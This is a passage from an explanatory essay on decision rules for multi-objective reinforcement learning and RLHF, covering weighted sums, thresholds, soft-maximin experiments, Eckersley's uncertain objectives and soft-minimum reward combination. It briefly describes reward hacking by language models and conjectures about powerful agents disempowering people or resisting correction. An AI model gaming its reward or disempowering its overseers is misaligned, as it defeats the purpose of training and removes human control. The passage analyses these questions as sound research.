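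A rule that can select a compromise in theory may still fail when the agent learns by trial and error. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared learning methods in small environments with discrete choices. Even with 11 different weightings, weighted sums missed solutions where the Pareto-optimal outcomes curve inward. The Chebyshev function, a non-linear rule based on the largest weighted distance from an ideal point, also left considerable gaps. A method designed to learn the whole set of Pareto-optimal outcomes found most of them.

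### Unsure of the weights or unsure of the threshold

Suppose the robot does not know how much compliance and autonomy matter to its patient, and assigns probabilities to the possible weightings. If it maximises the expected total, it acts on the mean weighting and takes action 1 or action 5. Uncertainty about the weights therefore does not strengthen the case that Vamplew and colleagues make. It gives the robot a reason to ask the patient, as in the assistance games described earlier, but no reason to choose a compromise that is not the best action under any weighting.

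Uncertainty about the threshold gives a different result. Suppose an action is worth its compliance score if its autonomy score reaches some minimum and nothing otherwise, and every minimum from 0 to 10 is equally likely. An autonomy score of $y$ then has a $y/10$ chance of being enough, so an action with compliance $x$ has an expected value of $xy/10$. This value is 0 for actions 1 and 5, 1.4 for actions 2 and 4, and 1.6 for action 3.

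The robot now chooses action 3 by maximising an ordinary expectation, just as C was chosen earlier when one of the candidates was the smaller-score rule. Averaging also removes the crude cut-off, because each extra point of autonomy now raises the value of any action with some compliance. Designers who think a patient needs some minimum of autonomy, but don't know what that minimum is, therefore have a better argument for action 3 than designers who are unsure of the weights.

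### Agents that may randomise

The argument for non-linear rules is weaker if the robot may choose its actions at random and the designers care only about average results. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that the expected returns of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may randomise, form a convex polytope, a solid shape with flat sides and no dents. (A *return* is the total reward from one run of a task.)

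A policy's expected return on each objective is a sum over every action in every situation, with each reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there. The possible frequencies satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities, so they form a polytope. The possible returns also form a polytope, because they are linear in the frequencies.

As with lotteries over a finite menu, every Pareto-optimal vector of expected returns is therefore supported. None of the care robot's three compromises is still Pareto-optimal, because mixtures of actions 1 and 5 beat them on average. For example, taking action 1 on 70% of days and action 5 on the rest gives (7, 3), which beats action 2. According to the paper, the result holds only for stochastic policies. It gives an example where weighted sums miss some of the Pareto-optimal deterministic choices.

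Non-linear rules are still useful here. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* shows that an agent with a linear rule never needs to randomise, because for every weighting, some deterministic policy is optimal. But a designer who wants the care robot to average (5, 5) cannot reliably get that result by adjusting the weights, because of the tie that Park and colleagues had to break.

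*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this with a smoothed version of the Chebyshev function. Among policies that meet the safety constraints, the method can recover every Pareto-optimal vector of expected returns by solving one problem for each set of preference weights. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, with $K$ objectives, the best policy under any strictly increasing rule is a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic Pareto-optimal policies. The care robot has two objectives, so it would need to mix at most two such policies.

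The same mathematics covers an agent that is unsure how its environment works. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the return under each possible model of the environment as a separate objective. Two standard planning problems are to maximize a weighted average of these returns and to maximize the lowest one. If the set of expected returns is convex, the minimax theorem applies, so the policy that does best in the worst case is also optimal for some weighting of the models.

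### Average returns and single episodes

A patient may not be happy with a robot that enforces every treatment on some days and none on others. Whether that matters depends on where the designer applies the non-linear function. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) names the two criteria compared earlier. *Scalarised expected returns* applies the function to the average return, and *expected scalarised returns* applies it to each episode (one complete run of the task) before averaging.

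Suppose each day is an episode, and a day is worth its compliance score if autonomy is at least 3 and nothing otherwise.

| Policy | Average return | Function applied to the average | Function applied to each day, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 3 every day | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Action 1 on 70% of days, action 5 on 30% | (7, 3) | 7 | 0 |

The mixed policy meets the minimum on average, but it is worthless when judged day by day, because the patient has no autonomy on some days and there is no compliance on the others. Convexity therefore removes the case for action 3 only when policies are judged by their averages.

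According to the guide, the first criterion is more common in multi-objective reinforcement learning and the second in game theory. The second is difficult partly for computational reasons. Many learning methods use the Bellman equation, which divides a policy's value into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. A non-linear function of a whole episode can't be divided this way. In the example, one more point of autonomy in the afternoon makes the day worthwhile if the morning provided 2, but changes nothing if the morning provided 0 or 5. So the robot has to remember the morning's scores, which greatly increases the number of situations it has to learn about.

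### The soft-maximin experiments

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) tested a smoother alternative to thresholds in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*. They wanted an agent that would give priority to its worst objective without ignoring the others. Their most successful rule, SFELLA, transforms the score on each objective and adds the results. The transformation is

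$$f(x) = \ln(x+1)\ \text{ if } x > 0, \qquad f(x) = 1 - e^{-x}\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

A score of 3 becomes 1.4 and a score of -3 becomes -19, so a loss on one objective outweighs a similar gain on another. The rule would choose C from the basic menu, because C scores 3.2 and A and B each score 2.4. It does so by changing each objective's scale, as the square roots at the start did.

The agents learned in four small grid worlds, each with a performance objective and an alignment objective that penalised side effects. In BreakableBottles, an agent delivers bottles and may break one by dropping it on the way. UnbreakableBottles is the same except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box and can get it stuck in a corner. In Doors, the quickest route leaves doors open, but the agent should close them.

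The baselines were a threshold rule from earlier work and a sum with equal weights. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and Smith and colleagues repeated every experiment 100 times. The table gives average scores during training. Its last column comes from a separate test in which they multiplied the alignment objective by 100.

| Environment | SFELLA | Threshold rule | Equal-weight sum | Sum with alignment × 100 |
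|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 6.05 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 27.42 |
| Sokoban | -10.29 | 10.76 | -14.97 | 10.86 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | -0.47 | 3.95 |

SFELLA did better than the threshold rule in three environments and much worse in Sokoban. After training, the threshold rule and the best of the new rules performed similarly.

The last column suggests that the equal-weight sum did badly because it had the wrong weights. Smith and colleagues also used a weighted sum to score the agents, with a point of alignment worth 10 to 50 points of performance. Multiplying alignment by 100 brings the linear agent closer to those weights. With that change, the agent beat the threshold rule everywhere, though only narrowly outside BreakableBottles, and either beat SFELLA or came close to it.

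An experiment scored by a weighted sum can show how well a rule performs when nobody has tuned the weights, but not that an agent needs a non-linear rule. The results with untuned weights are mixed. In BreakableBottles, multiplying the performance objective by anything from 0.01 to 100 kept SFELLA's score between 5.5 and 6.5, but multiplying the alignment objective by 100 lowered it to -3.49. SFELLA's advantage there also disappeared when it transformed each reward as it arrived instead of the agent's estimates of long-run reward.

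### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Replacing a linear function with a non-linear one still leaves the agent with a single function to maximise. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single function to maximise, linear or not. The paper's examples include autonomous weapons and software that allocates medical care.

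The argument starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, such as those of Gustaf Arrhenius, which combine several plausible conditions on when one population is better than another. Together the conditions form a cycle. A series of steps that each seem acceptable can lead from a small, very happy population to a huge one whose lives are barely worth living, but a further condition ranks the huge population below the small one. Any complete ranking of outcomes must therefore violate at least one condition. According to Eckersley, this also applies to non-linear functions and moral parliaments, because they too produce complete rankings.

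Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain. The system can treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. At least two comparisons in the cycle must then be uncertain, because if all but one were settled, they would settle the last one too. Alternatively, the system can assign a probability that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the cycle's $n$ conditions, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one condition must have a probability of $1/n$ or more of being violated.

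Averaging undercuts this proposal if the system uses it. The probabilities alone do not allow averaging, because they do not measure how much better one outcome is than another. But if the designers add a common scale and the system maximises expected value, it again has one complete ranking, which is certain to violate one of the conditions. It is then the kind of system Eckersley warned against, although its designers describe it as uncertain.

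Eckersley suggests other decision rules. The system could take the action most likely to be best if it leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Or it could choose at random among the actions that are likely enough to be best. These rules avoid averaging, but neither would select C if every candidate is linear, because C then has no chance of being best. Treating A, B and C as incomparable leaves C available but gives it no advantage over A or B. Eckersley concedes that none of the ways of acting on incomparable options is ideal.

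Averaging also poses a problem for two conjectures at the end of the paper. The first is that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that powerful agents whose objectives are uncertain will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Eckersley compares certainty about objectives to the certainty of totalitarian politics, but does not prove either conjecture.

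As the derivation showed, an agent certain that two objectives have equal weight makes the same choices as one that gives even odds to the weightings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), provided both maximise the expected total and neither can learn more. This holds even when some options would disempower people. So if the certain agent disempowers people in a case that the exception does not cover, the uncertain agent does too, and the second conjecture is false. When agents average over weightings, uncertainty can protect people only through the prospect of learning. That prospect gives the uncertain agent a reason to keep people able to correct it, but only while it expects their corrections to be worth more than it loses by waiting for them.

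### Language models with several reward models

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that score highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version. For several aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, multi-objective versions of this method combine the reward models in a weighted sum, as *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports. Constrained versions resemble the threshold rule. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes them as pursuing a primary objective while enforcing others as constraints.

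Several reward models can also be different estimates of the same thing. In 2024, Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining such estimates: using the mean, using the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The last two, more cautious methods reduced *reward hacking*, in which the language model exploits a reward model's errors to get high scores without giving better answers.

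Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. If $r$ is the uncertain reward for an answer, the language model should be trained on

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is the entropic risk measure from the discussion of risk aversion. It approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the lowest reward as $\beta$ shrinks. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the measure equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

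Suppose two equally credible reward models score three answers, with A getting 10 and 0, B getting 0 and 10, and C getting 4 from both. C has the highest $\tilde{r}$ when $\beta$ is below about 12. The penalty for departing from the starting model makes the trained model spread its answers instead of always giving the highest-scoring one. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and $\beta$ is 1 in both the formula and the penalty, training on the mean reward produces C about 16% of the time, while training on $\tilde{r}$ produces it about 93% of the time.

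Randomising between A and B does not help here, because the formula scores each answer separately, after the random choice has been made.

Ranking answers by their lowest reward depends on the zero point of each reward model's scores, which is arbitrary. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt fix only the differences between scores, so the first model would fit the comparisons equally well with 10 added to all its scores. Like the guaranteed bonus in the discussion of maximin, this addition switches the answer with the best lowest reward from C to B, but it doesn't change the ranking by mean reward.

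Hahami and colleagues consider using the lowest reward appropriate when the reward model could be wrong by almost any amount. They cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that using the lowest reward can work worse than using the mean if there are too few reward models or their errors are correlated. They present no training experiments of their own.

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra at Apple did train language models with a rule of this kind, as they report in *RVPO* (2026). Their concern is that a high average can hide a serious failure on one objective. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers. The method standardises the answers' scores on each objective by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then combines an answer's $M$ standardised scores, $z_1$ to $z_M$, with a *soft minimum*,

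$$-\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-k z_j}\right).$$

This is the previous formula with $k = 1/\beta$, except that it averages over objectives instead of over rival estimates of one reward. In effect, it treats each objective as equally likely to be the only one that matters. If A, B and C were the three answers in a group, their mean standardised scores would be 0.08 for A and B and -0.16 for C. The soft minimum with $k = 1$ is -0.53 for A and B and -0.16 for C, so training with it favours C.

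In the main experiment, Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Another language model checked each answer against 5 to 17 criteria. They then tested the trained models on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical questions. They trained each combination of method and model size five times, and report the average score at the best point in training and at the end.

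| Method | 3B: best, final | 7B: best, final | 14B: best, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of standardised scores | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.207, 0.042 |
| Weighted sum of raw scores | 0.179, 0.064 | 0.213, 0.035 | 0.232, 0.039 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167, 0.072 | 0.196, 0.160 | 0.242, 0.143 |
| Lowest standardised score | 0.180, 0.136 | 0.190, 0.041 | 0.243, 0.157 |
| Soft minimum | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.254, 0.217 |

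The experiment included two linear baselines, one of them a plain mean. At the best point in training, the soft minimum was only 0.001 ahead of the weighted sum for the two smaller model sizes and 0.022 ahead for the largest, where the soft minimum's standard deviation across runs was 0.017. Its clearer advantage was that models trained with it deteriorated less as training continued. This is useful, but it is weak evidence that good medical answers are unsupported compromises.

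The plain mean was also a limited test of linear weighting because, like the soft minimum, it ignored the criteria's priorities, such as 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. Multiplying the scores by these priorities before standardising them had no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the multiplication. When Montero and colleagues applied the priorities after standardising, the mean of a 7B model's scores led to a final result of 0.213, compared with 0.204 for the soft minimum without priorities. Each figure comes from a single run, and the soft minimum averaged 0.152 over five runs.

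The results also depended on $k$. In single runs with the 7B model, raising $k$ from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0. The schedule was chosen using the same medical task, without separate questions for tuning. A second experiment, on calling software tools, had only two rewards, and the soft minimum did about as well as the mean.

This kind of caution can also give an unreliable reward more influence. Montero and colleagues turned one criterion into pure noise by flipping the judge's verdict half the time. Choosing by the lowest score gave that criterion about 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, and the soft minimum gave it 1.2 times. They detected no effect on HealthBench scores but tested this only on the 3B model.
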